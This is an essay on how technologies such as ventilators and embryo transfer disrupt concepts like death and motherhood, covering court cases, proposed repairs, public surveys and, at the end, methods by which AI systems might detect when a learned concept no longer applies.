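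In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the Supreme Court of California had to decide which of two women was a boy's "natural mother". It applied the Uniform Parentage Act, which California had passed in 1975 to end the legal distinction between legitimate and illegitimate children. Under section 7003 of the Civil Code, a woman could establish that she was a child's mother by proving that she had given birth, or by other means in the act. Section 7015 extended the rules about fathers to mothers as far as practicable, and a man could prove paternity with a blood test. Both women therefore had acceptable proof, since Johnson had given birth to the boy and blood tests showed that Crispina Calvert was his genetic mother. But the court held that California law recognised only one natural mother for any child.

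This conflict resembles the one over "dead". The act accepted two signs of motherhood but allowed only one mother, which caused no difficulty while the woman who produced the egg also gave birth. Earlier usage didn't settle which sign mattered more. The majority discussed an old legal maxim that gestation demonstrates who the mother is. The maxim could mean that giving birth makes a woman the mother, or only that birth is conclusive evidence of a genetic link.

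People were nevertheless confident of opposite answers. The Los Angeles Times' *Appellate Court Rules Against O.C. Surrogate* reports that a lower court found existing law led to "one inevitable destination", the Calverts. When the case reached the higher court, Justice Joyce Kennard pointed out that Johnson could be the mother by traditional standards, since she had carried the child for nine months and gone through labour. "How can you deny all that?" she asked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Cool to O.C. Surrogate Mother's Case*.

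The majority admitted that the act wasn't written with surrogacy in mind, but replied that courts often apply statutes to unforeseen cases. It cited the burglary conviction of a man who entered a home to sell fraudulent securities. The comparison is weaker than the court suggested, because the burglary statute led to one answer in a case its drafters probably hadn't imagined, while the Parentage Act led to two answers in the surrogacy case.

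The court chose between them by looking at what the women had intended. It held that when one woman provides the egg and another gives birth, the natural mother is the one who meant to bring about the birth of a child she would raise as her own, which in this case was Crispina Calvert. The same rule favours the woman who gives birth if she has used a donor's egg and means to keep the baby.

Kennard dissented. The majority had argued that the boy would not exist without the Calverts' plan, and she answered that he would not exist without Johnson either. The majority had also quoted a suggestion that people who first conceive of a child in their minds deserve credit as its conceivers. Kennard thought this reasoning suited songs and inventions, which people can own. She would have asked which woman's motherhood would be best for the child. The Harvard law professor Martha Field told the Los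 Angeles Times (1993) that the ruling "puts a contract above family law".

Kennard was right that both women were indispensable. The majority's better argument was that a child needs definite parents from birth. Under its rule, the Calverts would be responsible even if neither woman wanted the boy, while under Kennard's rule nobody would know who his mother was until a judge had compared the candidates. But rules that don't depend on intention can be just as certain. A 1988 model law, which California hadn't adopted, made the woman who gave birth the mother unless a court had approved the surrogacy agreement before conception. Under that law, Johnson would have been the mother.

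So when the case began, there was no determinate answer to which woman was the one natural mother. Most other questions about motherhood still had answers. A doctor who wanted the boy's family history of disease would have asked about Crispina Calvert. Decisions about the pregnancy belonged to Johnson, and the contract acknowledged that she alone could decide whether to have an abortion, although another clause contradicted this. People could say which woman they meant by using new expressions such as "birth mothers", "legal mothers" and "gestational host", which The Christian Science Monitor's *Surrogacy's Perils* recorded at the time.

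The requirement that there be only one mother could also be dropped. In 1993 the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to recognise both women, but the majority declined because this would diminish Crispina Calvert's role. In 2005 the Supreme Court of California applied the same act to a woman whose female partner had given birth to twins. She had agreed to raise them, supported her partner's insemination and treated the twins as her own, so the court held that she was also their parent and had to support them. Motherhood therefore falls between the concepts that survive and those that break. People could answer most questions about it by asking what they needed to know, and the remaining one was difficult partly because the law required a single answer.

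### The verdicts

The table gives the results for the three main cases and, for comparison, motherhood. The entries for death and motherhood describe the position before courts or legislatures chose a rule.

| Concept | Condition that lets one rule serve every use | What removes it | A question that still has an answer | An indeterminate question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Heartbeat, breathing and brain function fail together | Ventilator | Is a patient alive during bypass surgery? | Is a brain-dead patient with a beating heart dead? |
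| Person | At most one living being continues a person's life | Copying (imagined) | How much do Anna's copies owe her bank in total? | Which copy, if either, is married to Tom? |
| Consent | The treatment doesn't produce the will that approves it | Deep brain stimulation | Does a patient consent if she wants the same thing with the current on and off? | Does Ruth consent to continued stimulation? |
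| Mother | The woman who produces the egg gives birth | Embryo transfer | Whose family history of disease matters? | Which woman is the one natural mother? |

None of these concepts has broken completely, so asking which questions a technology has left without an answer is more useful than asking whether it has broken a concept.

### Severity and inference

The philosophers who recast conceptual disruption in terms of constitutive principles also grade it by how urgently people need a conceptual change. A disruption is mild if people lack a word, as with exoplanets, but have no doubt about whether an existing concept applies. It is moderate if people are unsure but can manage for a while with the concepts they have. Before "privacy" was a recognised concept, for example, they could describe an intrusive photographer as violating someone's dignity or liberty. It is severe if no such stopgap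 exists. The philosophers class the disruption caused by the ventilator as severe because "alive" and "dead" exclude each other and so can't be combined into a temporary description.

This scale seems to conflate how badly concepts conflict with how soon someone has to act. Copying Anna would produce as sharp a conflict as the ventilator did, but nobody needs to resolve it, because no copying machine exists. As a stopgap, doctors with ventilated patients could say "coma dépassé" or "she will never wake", but they still couldn't tell a surgeon whether taking her heart would be homicide. Listing the uses of a concept is a better guide to urgency, because it shows which decisions can't wait. The philosophers do describe their grades as only indicative, and accept that severity also depends on how widely and deeply a disruption affects people.

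Philosophers also disagree about whether technologies change concepts or only conceptions, the ways people interpret and apply a concept that stays the same, much as Henry Beecher believed about death. In *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* (2023), Guido Löhr argues that philosophers of technology can avoid this question by looking at the inferences that connect concepts. In 1920 people could infer "she isn't dead" from "her heart is beating". By the 1970s many doctors no longer accepted this inference, a change that matters to a surgeon whether or not it makes "dead" a new concept.

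This fits the four questions, since a list of a concept's uses is largely a list of the inferences people draw from it. But inferences can change without the concept breaking. A blank signature line was once good evidence that nobody had agreed to a contract, and electronic signatures made that inference unreliable. To tell this case from the ventilator case, one still has to ask whether the concept's purpose determines an answer.

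### Whether anyone can know in advance

Lane raises a deeper objection, based on Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. Saul Kripke's well-known example casts doubt on the common idea that someone who understands a rule has already settled how to apply it to new cases. A woman who has never added numbers larger than 57 works out that 57 + 68 is 125. All her earlier additions also fit a strange rule under which the answer is 5. She could appeal to a further rule about how to interpret the first, but that rule would need interpreting too. Lane concludes that 125 counts as going on in the same way only because the woman's community treats it as such.

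On this view, disruption occurs when a community stops agreeing about what counts as applying a concept in the same way as before. People need this agreement to argue productively. Ordinary moral quarrels don't count as disruption, since Lane regards heated disagreement as part of healthy moral inquiry. Nothing deeper explains the agreement, so nobody can predict when it will fail, even with complete knowledge of a future technology. A situation is disruptive partly because the community regards it that way, so disruption is not an objective defect in a concept.

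Lane is right that past usage can't predict what people will say, as the story of the islanders' bird suggests. But Kripke's doubt applies equally to every rule, so it can't explain why people disagreed about "dead" after the ventilator was introduced but not about addition. Much of the explanation is that the ventilator separated heartbeat from brain function, which a physiologist could have described before anyone disagreed. Identifying such separations can help show where a concept may break, even though it can't predict when.

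The four questions will therefore produce false alarms. People may happen to agree on one candidate rule so quickly that nobody notices the alternatives. Lane discusses an imaginary world in which the contraceptive pill arrives and everyone adjusts to it. Someone in that world who had warned of trouble would have been wrong about what people would do, though perhaps right that their old norms didn't settle how to respond to the pill.

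Experiments might reduce false alarms. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose putting people into controlled simulations of technologies that don't yet exist and measuring what they think and do. The simulations can be short written stories, mock phone apps, virtual reality or robots that a hidden person controls. One of their examples is the Moral Machine, which collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. An earlier study had found that people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible when they answered as citizens, but to protect the passengers when they answered as buyers.

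The same method could test whether a concept will survive a new technology. Rahwan and colleagues mention ectogenesis, the growth of a foetus in an artificial womb, which would mean that no woman gives birth. Researchers would learn more by asking participants who may stop the process, who must take the baby home and who should pay if the machine fails than by asking "who is the mother?" If participants named the same person each time, the concept would probably survive. If their answers differed between questions, as they did when people assigned a fine and a prison sentence after an imagined brain swap, lawmakers would know which uses of the concept were likely to cause trouble. The researchers should also vary the order of the questions, in case the first affects the answers to the rest.

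Rahwan and colleagues give three reasons such findings may not last. Participants may be poor at predicting how they would react. The real technology may differ from the simulated one. For example, surveys about twenty years ago asked about using nanotechnology to improve people's minds, which it never did. And society may change in the meantime, as it did when the Covid-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. They therefore recommend studying technologies that have at least a small prototype and whose effects will be fairly quick and moderate, none of which is true of copying a person.

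Suppose researchers in 1945 had asked doctors and families whether a patient was dead if a machine kept her heart beating after her brain had stopped. The answers might well have differed. But the researchers would probably have missed much of what later made the question urgent, because surgeons couldn't yet transplant hearts. Even a clear split wouldn't prove that the question was indeterminate, because the researchers would still have to work out why people disagreed.

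### Contested purposes

The weakest step in the procedure is its appeal to a concept's purpose. *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters* (van de Poel, 2025) argues that many concepts have no single well-defined function. Specific concepts have one, usually because professionals designed them for a particular setting. Generic concepts, such as freedom, nature and control, serve many functions in many settings. Engineers use "control" when they design thermostats, and courts use it when they assign blame. The difference is one of degree, but it matters because a clear function provides a standard for judging whether a concept works.

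According to van de Poel, the Harvard committee on brain death succeeded because it designed a specific concept for a few medical purposes and left the generic concepts of life and death alone. In 1957, when anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII whether an unconscious patient on a ventilator was dead, he referred the question back to the medical profession. Van de Poel takes this as a sign that only a medical concept was at stake, and rejects the claim that experts began by redefining death.

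That describes the committee's approach well, but the separation was never complete. People object to taking hearts from patients who are alive in the ordinary sense, so surgeons needed these patients to be dead in that same sense. Bruce Tucker's family sued for wrongful death, and Jahi McMath's family didn't think they were disputing a technical term. When a specific concept gets its authority from a generic one, disagreement about what the generic concept is for also affects the specific one.

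Van de Poel suggests that some generic concepts may be what W. B. Gallie called "essentially contested", meaning that no definition could win general acceptance. If so, anyone who says what such a concept is for is taking a side in the dispute. They may also choose the purpose that gives the answer they want. For example, a hospital short of beds might choose a purpose for the concept of death that lets it declare patients dead sooner.

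A partial safeguard is to repeat the last of the four questions for every purpose that people seriously defend. The patient on bypass is alive whether "dead" is meant to guide doctors, protect donors or tell a family when to mourn, so that verdict doesn't depend on which purpose someone prefers. The verdict in *Johnson v. Calvert* is less secure, because the majority gave more weight to certainty and Kennard to the welfare of the individual child. Verdicts about punishment may be the least secure, because people who disagree about its purpose can apply the procedure carefully to Anna's copies and still disagree about who should go to prison.

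## Repairing a broken concept

A hospital has to decide what to do about Vera, who is brain-dead and on a ventilator, even while philosophers disagree about what the concept of death is for. People have proposed four ways to repair the concept.

| Repair | What it means for Vera | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine "dead" | She is dead for every purpose, or alive for every purpose | One answer will suit some decisions badly |
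| Split the concept by role | Surgeons may take her heart, but nobody may bury her yet | Every rule about death needs its own threshold |
| Add a new concept | She is "brain-dead" | A new word doesn't tell anyone what to do |
| Keep "dead" as an acknowledged legal fiction | The law treats her as dead, although she may not be | The public has to know about the fiction and accept it |

### One definition for every purpose

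A new definition of "dead" keeps the connections to other concepts that make the word useful. Once a statute counts Vera as dead, her husband is a widower, her heirs inherit, and surgeons who take her heart aren't committing homicide. Legislators therefore don't have to rewrite the laws on marriage, inheritance or murder. The American act and the European panels' brain-based definition both repair the concept this way.

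But a single definition has to serve every purpose, even though the condition that once made this easy no longer holds. Suppose a legislature defined death as the permanent loss of consciousness. An undertaker could then legally bury Una, who will never be conscious again, while she was still breathing. Doctors would also struggle to apply the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have no validated test for permanent loss of consciousness, and neurologists' guidance now rejects "permanent vegetative state" as a diagnosis.

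Returning to circulation as the only standard for death would make it harder for people who need organs to get them. According to Advisory Board's *How do we determine death?*, patients declared brain-dead make up just over 2% of hospital deaths in the United States but most deceased organ donors. In 2022 a member of the committee revising the American act suggested dropping the brain standard, but the committee voted against it.

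### Different thresholds for different decisions

In 1993 Amir Halevy and Baruch Brody proposed giving up the search for a single line between life and death. Under their proposal, doctors could stop treatment without the family's agreement once a patient had irreversibly lost consciousness. Surgeons could take organs once she met the usual tests for brain death, and undertakers could begin their work once her heart had stopped. Una's doctors could therefore stop treating her, but surgeons couldn't take her organs.

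Brody thought a patient like Vera is neither fully alive nor fully dead. Critics reply that families would have to say things like "Grandmother is partly dead". That isn't a serious problem, because people could keep the word "dead" for patients whose hearts have stopped and allow organ donation earlier. But surgeons would then be taking organs from patients who were not yet dead, so legislators would have to abandon the dead donor rule.

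A bigger problem is the number of thresholds. Robert Veatch's list of "death behaviours", the things people do when someone dies, includes autopsies, mourning rituals and the transfer of property. Halevy and Brody's three thresholds don't cover all of these, and some of the behaviours need to start together. *Contemporary Criteria for the Declaration of Death* (2021) explains that in Jewish law, the duty to heal or comfort the dying person ends at death, and the duties to bury her, mourn her and comfort the bereaved begin. Her family can't easily mourn her while they still have a duty to heal her. They also need a date for the yahrzeit, the yearly commemoration of her death, though they could pick one by convention.

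Many people may already separate some of these questions. *A scoping review of the perceptions of death* (Skowronski, Ramnani and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey of 189 members of the Canadian public. Asked about a patient whose heart had stopped seconds earlier, 46% agreed that he was dead, but only 24% agreed that surgeons could remove his heart. Of all respondents, 58% wanted different definitions of death for organ donation. The researchers recruited people at a public festival and paid them five dollars each, so the percentages may not hold for Canadians in general.

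### Letting people choose

Veatch wanted the definition of death to vary between people instead of between decisions. He and Lainie Friedman Ross proposed letting each person choose a standard based on circulation, the brain or consciousness. Díaz-Cobacho, Molina-Pérez and Rodríguez-Arias (2023), in *Death pluralism*, explain that the choice is limited to standards about which experts seriously disagree. Under this limit, nobody could choose to count as alive while their body decomposed, and parents couldn't declare a healthy baby dead.

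Some places already allow a limited choice, though none offers the consciousness standard. The American entries in the table are based on *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* (Ludka, Hurse and Brummett, 2025).

| Place | Vera's status by default | What she or her family can do |
|---|---|---|
| New York and California | Dead | Get a limited period of continued support |
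| New Jersey | Dead | Object on religious grounds, so that she is legally alive until her heart stops |
| Israel | Dead | Object on religious grounds |
| Japan | Alive | Accept the brain standard so that she can donate organs |

Critics of letting people choose a standard of death object that doctors would have to treat patients in the same condition in opposite ways. If an attacker left two victims brain-dead, he could be guilty of murdering one but only of assaulting the other, depending on which standard each had chosen. This result is awkward, but a victim's beliefs can already affect whether an attacker has killed her. In an English case from 1975, a man stabbed a Jehovah's Witness, who refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds and died. The court held the attacker responsible for her death.

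Letting people choose a definition of death could also lead to abuse. Díaz-Cobacho and colleagues imagine a son who keeps his father legally alive to collect his pension, or has him declared dead to inherit his house. They reply that relatives of patients in irreversible comas already face such temptations. Young children are a harder problem, because they have no views about death and their parents would have to choose for them.

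New Jersey's exemption covers only religious objections, so a family that rejected brain death after reading Alan Shewmon's studies of long-term survivors would not qualify. During the failed revision of the American act, some groups asked for a "conscience clause" that would also cover philosophical objections. The Catholic Medical Association supported a clause on grounds of religious freedom, while the American Society of Transplant Surgeons and several state hospital associations opposed one.

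Díaz-Cobacho and colleagues think people should be able to opt out because experts disagree about whether brain death is death, not because doctors should indulge mistaken families. If experts ever agreed, dissenters would lose the full right to opt out and keep only an accommodation. But if the question has no determinate answer, more evidence won't produce agreement, and the full right could last indefinitely.

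### New words and moral reasons

Some philosophers want more new terms like "brain death". *When does life end?* (Nowak 2025) borrows a comparison from Alan and Elisabeth Shewmon, who likened people today to settlers from the tropics who arrive in the Arctic with only one word for snow.

Nowak distinguishes three senses of "alive". In the simple sense, something is alive if its internal processes keep it from reaching equilibrium with its surroundings. Vera is alive in this sense, but so is a kidney that a machine is keeping fresh. In the organismal sense, whether something is alive depends on which branch of biology's definition one uses. For example, *Death as the extinction of the source of value* describes an immunological definition, on which an organism is a collection of parts that don't provoke immune attacks on one another. In the social sense, someone is alive if she is still one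 of us.

Nowak wants the law to use the social sense and to define death as the permanent inability to have interests. He argues that a conscious being whose organs had all been replaced by machines might not count as an organism, but would still have interests that the law should protect. He offers this definition as a basis for consensus, but people who hold biological life sacred don't think that only interests matter, so they have little reason to accept it.

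Shewmon suggested a different pair of terms in 2010. Someone "passes away" when consciousness and circulation stop permanently, and "deanimation" occurs when they stop irreversibly. Doctors and relatives could act once someone had passed away, without knowing when deanimation happened. *When are you dead enough to be a donor?* objects that it isn't clear why anyone should introduce the word "deanimation", since Shewmon himself concedes that very few situations call for it.

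More precise words help people say what they mean, but they don't settle what to do, as with *coma dépassé*. In *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, Halsband (2025) uses the example of brain death to argue that people often overstate what conceptual engineering can do. A new concept can guide action only if people connect it to moral reasons. Halsband proposes making that connection through reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls. People compare their judgments about particular cases with general principles and revise either until the two fit together.

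Suppose a committee starts with three judgments:

- Surgeons may take Vera's heart if she had agreed to donate it.
- Nobody may bury Una while she is breathing.
- Nobody may take vital organs from a conscious patient whose circulation depends on a machine.

The committee considers the principle that we may treat anyone who has permanently lost consciousness as dead. This fits the first and last judgments, but it would allow Una's burial. The committee could limit the principle to organ donation, but then surgeons could take Una's organs as well as Vera's. If members can't accept that, they need a reason for treating the two women differently. They could point out that Una breathes unaided, but they would have to explain why breathing matters. They would then have reasons for what they let doctors do to brain-dead patients, as well as a name for the condition.

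Halsband is right that the name alone isn't enough, but reflective equilibrium doesn't guarantee agreement. A committee whose firmest judgment was that removing a beating heart kills the donor would probably reach a different result.

### An acknowledged legal fiction

Shah's *Piercing the Veil* (2015) describes a legal fiction as something the law treats as true for a particular purpose, though people know that it is false or don't know that it is true. The usual example is that corporations are persons. Truog and Miller's *Changing the Conversation About Brain Death* compares "legally dead" with "legally blind". Many legally blind people can see a little, but officials use a clear cutoff to decide who qualifies for help. Truog and Miller think that brain death can similarly be a legitimate legal status without being biological death.

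Shah, Truog and Miller had already worked on this idea together in *Death and legal fictions* (2011), which argues that the law relies on two unacknowledged fictions, one for brain-dead patients and another for patients whose circulation recently stopped. They consider the resulting practices largely ethical, but object that nobody has told the public that surgeons are taking vital organs from living donors. Complete openness would require large changes to the law, so as a second-best solution they recommend acknowledging the fictions.

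One advantage of an acknowledged fiction is that courts can decline to use it where it doesn't serve its purpose. Shah would set it aside when people have religious or moral objections, when families seek insurance payments for extended care, when a brain-dead woman is pregnant, and in biomedical research. In 2013 a Texas hospital kept Marlise Muñoz on a ventilator against her husband's wishes because she was pregnant. A judge ordered the hospital to stop because the state's law on treating pregnant patients did not apply to someone who was legally dead. Shah complains that courts have not weighed the constitutional rights of women in this position against the state's interests, which the judge could avoid doing by calling Muñoz dead.

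Critics call the fiction deceptive and undemocratic. Shah replies in *Rethinking brain death as a legal fiction* that the fiction is justifiable only if people are open about it. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* points out that neither the public nor most medical staff know they are using a fiction. It also raises a problem that openness wouldn't solve. If the law may treat Vera as dead because she can no longer feel anything or be harmed, it could treat Una as dead for the same reason.

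Openness might reduce the supply of organs less than people fear. Skowronski and colleagues describe a survey in which researchers told 1,096 Americans that removing organs from an irreversibly comatose patient would cause his death. Even so, 71% thought such donation should be legal, and 76% of those generally willing to donate said they would donate in these circumstances. People may feel differently at a relative's bedside. But if these answers are sincere, legislators might be able to change the dead donor rule and do without the fiction.

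The word "fiction" is also a problem. An optician can measure how much a legally blind person sees, but no test shows whether Vera is really alive. If that question is indeterminate, a law that counts her as dead stipulates an answer without contradicting a known fact. Shah's description covers this case because it includes things that people don't know to be true. But a family that hears doctors call her death a fiction will probably conclude that she is alive.

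### Keeping a concept useful

Philosophers often describe conceptual engineering as improving concepts. For example, Sally Haslanger has proposed new accounts of "woman" and "man" to help in the fight for gender equality. Jeroen Hopster and Guido Löhr argue that engineering after a technological disruption usually aims instead to keep a working set of concepts from getting worse, which they call adaptation. Nobody in 1920 needed the concept of brain death, so introducing it then would not have been an improvement. By the 1960s doctors couldn't always tell the living from the dead, and the new concept restored that ability. Adaptation can also mean defending an old concept, as when philosophers refuse to call a relationship with a robot "love" because the robot has no feelings or intentions.

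This explains well why the repair happened when it did. But Hopster and Löhr also hold that "brain death" allowed people to go on using "alive" and "dead" as before. That is harder to accept, because a steady heartbeat no longer shows that a patient is alive. After the repair, doctors could still use "dead" to determine when they could stop treatment, but the word no longer fit what relatives see and feel at the bedside. A repair that preserves one function of a concept can damage another, so people who adapt a concept still have to decide which functions matter most.

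Hopster and Löhr call a concept misaligned when it is easy to apply but no longer expresses its users' considered values. Hopster and colleagues give the example of the democratic public sphere. Social media gives citizens and non-citizens equal access to debates that shape a country's political agenda. People still recognise these debates as the country's public sphere, but the participants no longer match the group of people who are supposed to govern themselves. Because the concept seems to work, users may not notice the problem until they think about the ethics.

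A repair can create a misalignment. An American doctor can now declare Vera dead without hesitation, which makes it easy to overlook the conflict between people who value consciousness and people who value biological life. Shah, Truog and Miller make a similar point about unacknowledged fictions. But misalignment is harder to establish than a gap or a conflict, because people who disagree about values will also disagree about whether a concept expresses the right ones.

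### Authority and control

It isn't obvious who should choose the repair. Díaz-Cobacho and colleagues argue that doctors have the expertise to show that a brain has stopped working, but not to show that a working brain is necessary for life. Many health professionals seem reluctant to claim that authority. In one survey in France, Spain and the United States, 41% of those surveyed thought that doctors should not declare brain-dead patients dead against the wishes of the family or the patient.

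Bioethicists aren't neutral either. According to Nowak, some mainly represent people waiting for organs, others religious communities, and others patients who want to make informed choices. A committee therefore has reason to include all these groups, but it still needs a way to decide whose interests should prevail. Legislatures can at least answer to voters, though a majority might still impose its view of death on a religious minority.

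Herman Cappelen raises a more basic difficulty in *Fixing Language* (2018). He argues that what our words mean depends on their history, on how other people use them and on facts about the world, most of which we don't know and can't control. So nobody can change a meaning just by deciding to. He still thinks people should try, but without expecting much control over the result.

Cappelen's objection is stronger against some repairs than others. A legislature can decide that a surgeon who takes Vera's heart has not committed homicide, whatever "dead" means in ordinary speech. Halevy and Brody's thresholds would work even if nobody changed how they used the word. But a redefinition meant to change how families understand death works only if they adopt it, and surveys give some idea of how many have.

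### How far "brain death" has spread

In a 2004 telephone survey of 1,351 people in Ohio, more than 98% had heard of brain death. Skowronski and colleagues report that only 33.7% thought a brain-dead person was legally dead, while 43.3% chose "as good as dead" and 16.3% thought the person was alive. When the interviewers described a hypothetical brain-dead patient, 86.2% classified the patient as dead. But 57.2% also classified a patient in a coma as dead, and 34.1% a patient in a vegetative state. Many respondents had therefore heard the term without learning the distinction it was meant to draw.

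Teaching people the distinction helps but doesn't make them accept it. In late 2023, Ludka and colleagues showed 1,386 American adults a two-minute video about brain death. They then described a patient whom a neurologist had found brain-dead but whose family said he wasn't dead until his heart stopped. When asked, 81.1% said the patient was dead under current US law. In an earlier Canadian study without a video, 67.2% believed a brain-dead patient was dead, though differences between the studies make the comparison rough.

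Participants then rated how far they agreed with several statements about further care. The table combines everyone who at least somewhat agreed.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| The hospital should have to continue treatment if the family rejects brain death | 41.9% |
| I would want further treatment for myself | 24.4% |
| I would want further treatment for a family member | 27.3% |
| The team should attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops and the family asks | 47.2% |

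Among those who knew the patient was legally dead, 34.1% still thought the hospital should have to continue treatment. Some may not have accepted brain death as death, while others may have thought grieving families deserve a say. The second is plausible because fewer people wanted treatment for themselves than would require it for a stranger. Support also had limits, since 71.6% thought the family should pay.

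Acceptance of brain death varies widely between countries, even among medical professionals. Skowronski and colleagues describe a survey of 19,537 critical care staff in 11 countries. In Norway, 94.7% agreed that brain death is a valid determination of death, compared with 36.4% in Japan. Japan's law lets people choose the brain standard only for organ donation, but the survey can't show whether the law shaped these attitudes or resulted from them.

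Even specialists who use the concept disagree about why it applies. For *A survey of American neurologists about brain death*, Joffe, Anton and colleagues (2012) wrote to 500 neurologists and received 218 replies. Only 27% justified brain death by the organism's loss of integration, which was the official reason behind the American act. The most common justification, given by 48%, was the loss of consciousness. Neurologists who disagree about this can still agree that Vera is dead, but their reasons would lead them to different conclusions about Una.

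## How a machine could detect the break

Hospitals discovered that the concept "dead" had broken only when they already had patients like Vera. An AI system that acts on moral concepts would ideally notice sooner. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with an imagined police AI that has learned that death means the heart stopping. It would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing patients who were recovering from the operation.

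They call this model splintering, which happens when conditions change so much that definitions that used to work no longer do. They think it can happen to any concept outside mathematics, because such concepts refer to features that usually occur together. They call the remedy concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Splintering is related to distribution shift, the machine learning term for a difference between the cases in a model's training data and those it now processes.

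The transplant example shows a milder problem than a broken concept. Everyone agrees that the patients are alive, so the concept of death is intact, but the police AI has learned a poor rule for applying it. A few labelled examples might fix that. They wouldn't help with Vera, because people who know all the facts about her disagree about the label. Splintering covers both situations, but a useful detector has to distinguish them.

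### Goals written for an outdated model

De Blanc (2011) described an earlier, more formal version of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. If an agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, those things may no longer be there when it adopts a better model. For example, a programmer might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. Atoms aren't clearly defined objects in quantum physics, so an agent that switched to a quantum model would lose its definition of temperature. The entry *ontology identification* makes the same point about the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which people chose for its precision. Diamond is carbon whose atoms each bond to four others, but the agent's representation of carbon atoms can still change.

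An agent could avoid this by pursuing only certain sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejected that approach because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and its inputs are only a proxy for those changes. He tried to translate the goal instead.

In his example, an agent's model contains a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searched for a map, φ, that gives the probability that each new cell corresponds to each old one, and for a second map in the other direction. Good maps let either model stand in for the other. If the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the effect of a step there and translates the result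 back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The maps should also preserve what the agent senses. The value of a new cell s is then the average value of the old cells o that it maps to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

The table shows the best map from ten runs. Its last column applies the map to the goal of standing in the third cell from the left, which de Blanc didn't consider.

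| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's own goal survives the change because the new corridor still has a right end. The other goal, the third cell, is harder to carry over. In the old corridor, that cell was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, so the programmer never had to say which mattered. In the new corridor, "two steps from the left" means cell 3 and "one step from the right" means cell 4. The map favours the second rule because of how the models fit together, regardless of why the programmer wanted the agent there. De Blanc presented the method as ad hoc and noted that it becomes impractical for large models. Its more basic limitation is that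 it always produces values, even when someone should first ask what the goal was for.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a general policy for such changes. If something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should by default transfer the value to what it consists of. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The article recommends that they go on valuing warmth, now understood as moving particles, rather than conclude that nothing is really warm.

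This is good advice when there is one thing to transfer the value to. The article also discusses "complex rescues", such as when people had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fire as one kind of warmth. They might decide to value both, or change how they feel about one of them. "Dead" needs a complex rescue, and valuing both isn't enough, because the heart and the brain lead to opposite answers about whether a surgeon may operate on Vera. So before a system rebinds a goal, it needs to find out whether the old concept covered more than one thing.

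### A score for disagreement

One way is to compare candidate rules directly:

1. Collect the settled cases.
2. Find several different rules that fit all of them.
3. Give each rule a weight for how plausible it is, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Apply every rule to the new case and measure how much the rules disagree.

Entropy is a convenient measure. If p is the total weight of the rules that count a patient as dead, the score in bits is:

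H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 0 when all the rules agree and 1 when they split evenly. In an invented example, the circulation rule has a weight of 0.3, the whole-brain rule 0.5 and the consciousness rule 0.2.

| Patient | Weight of the rules that count the patient as dead | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 0 | 0 |
| Cold corpse | 1 | 0 |
| Vera (brain-dead, on a ventilator) | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.88 |
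| Una (permanently unconscious, breathing) | 0.2 | 0.72 |

The 0.7 isn't the probability that Vera is dead, because there may be no hidden fact about whether she is. The gap between 0.88 and 0.72 doesn't mean much either, since both women would score 0.92 if all three rules had equal weight. Which patients score zero doesn't depend on the weights, provided that every rule has some weight. But the weights matter again if the threshold is above zero. For example, a lone dissenting rule with a weight of 0.01 would produce a score of only 0.08, which could fall below the threshold.

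The score needs a correction when facts are missing. Suppose rescuers can't reach a man in a crashed car, and he is equally likely to be unhurt or long dead. Every rule then gives a 50% chance that he is dead, so the entropy is 1 bit although the rules agree completely. Subtracting the average uncertainty within each rule fixes this:

disagreement = H(weighted average of the rules' answers) − weighted average of H(each rule's answer)

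For the man in the car, the corrected score is 1 − 1 = 0. For Vera, it is 0.88 − 0 = 0.88, because each rule gives her a definite status. The corrected score therefore separates questions that need a better test from those that a better test won't settle.

A high score doesn't prove that the question is indeterminate. If someone adds the old rule that a stopped heart means death, a patient in bypass surgery also gets a positive score, even though every purpose people use "dead" for favours counting her as alive. The score only identifies cases where we need to ask what the concept is for.

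### Getting rules out of training data

Philosophers have already written down the rules for "dead", but a system that learns a concept from examples has no such list. Ordinary training gives it only one rule, usually the simplest that fits the examples. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a way to learn several rules. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a program could label them perfectly using either the animal or the ground. A photograph of a cow in the desert would show which rule it had learned.

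Their method, DivDis, trains a neural network with two or more outputs, called heads. Each head must label the training photographs correctly. The heads must also make statistically independent predictions on a second, unlabeled set of photographs that includes the unusual combinations. Independence works better than opposition because a head could always contradict the other while using the same feature. The system then picks the photographs on which the heads differ most, gets labels for a few of them, and keeps the head that predicts those labels best.

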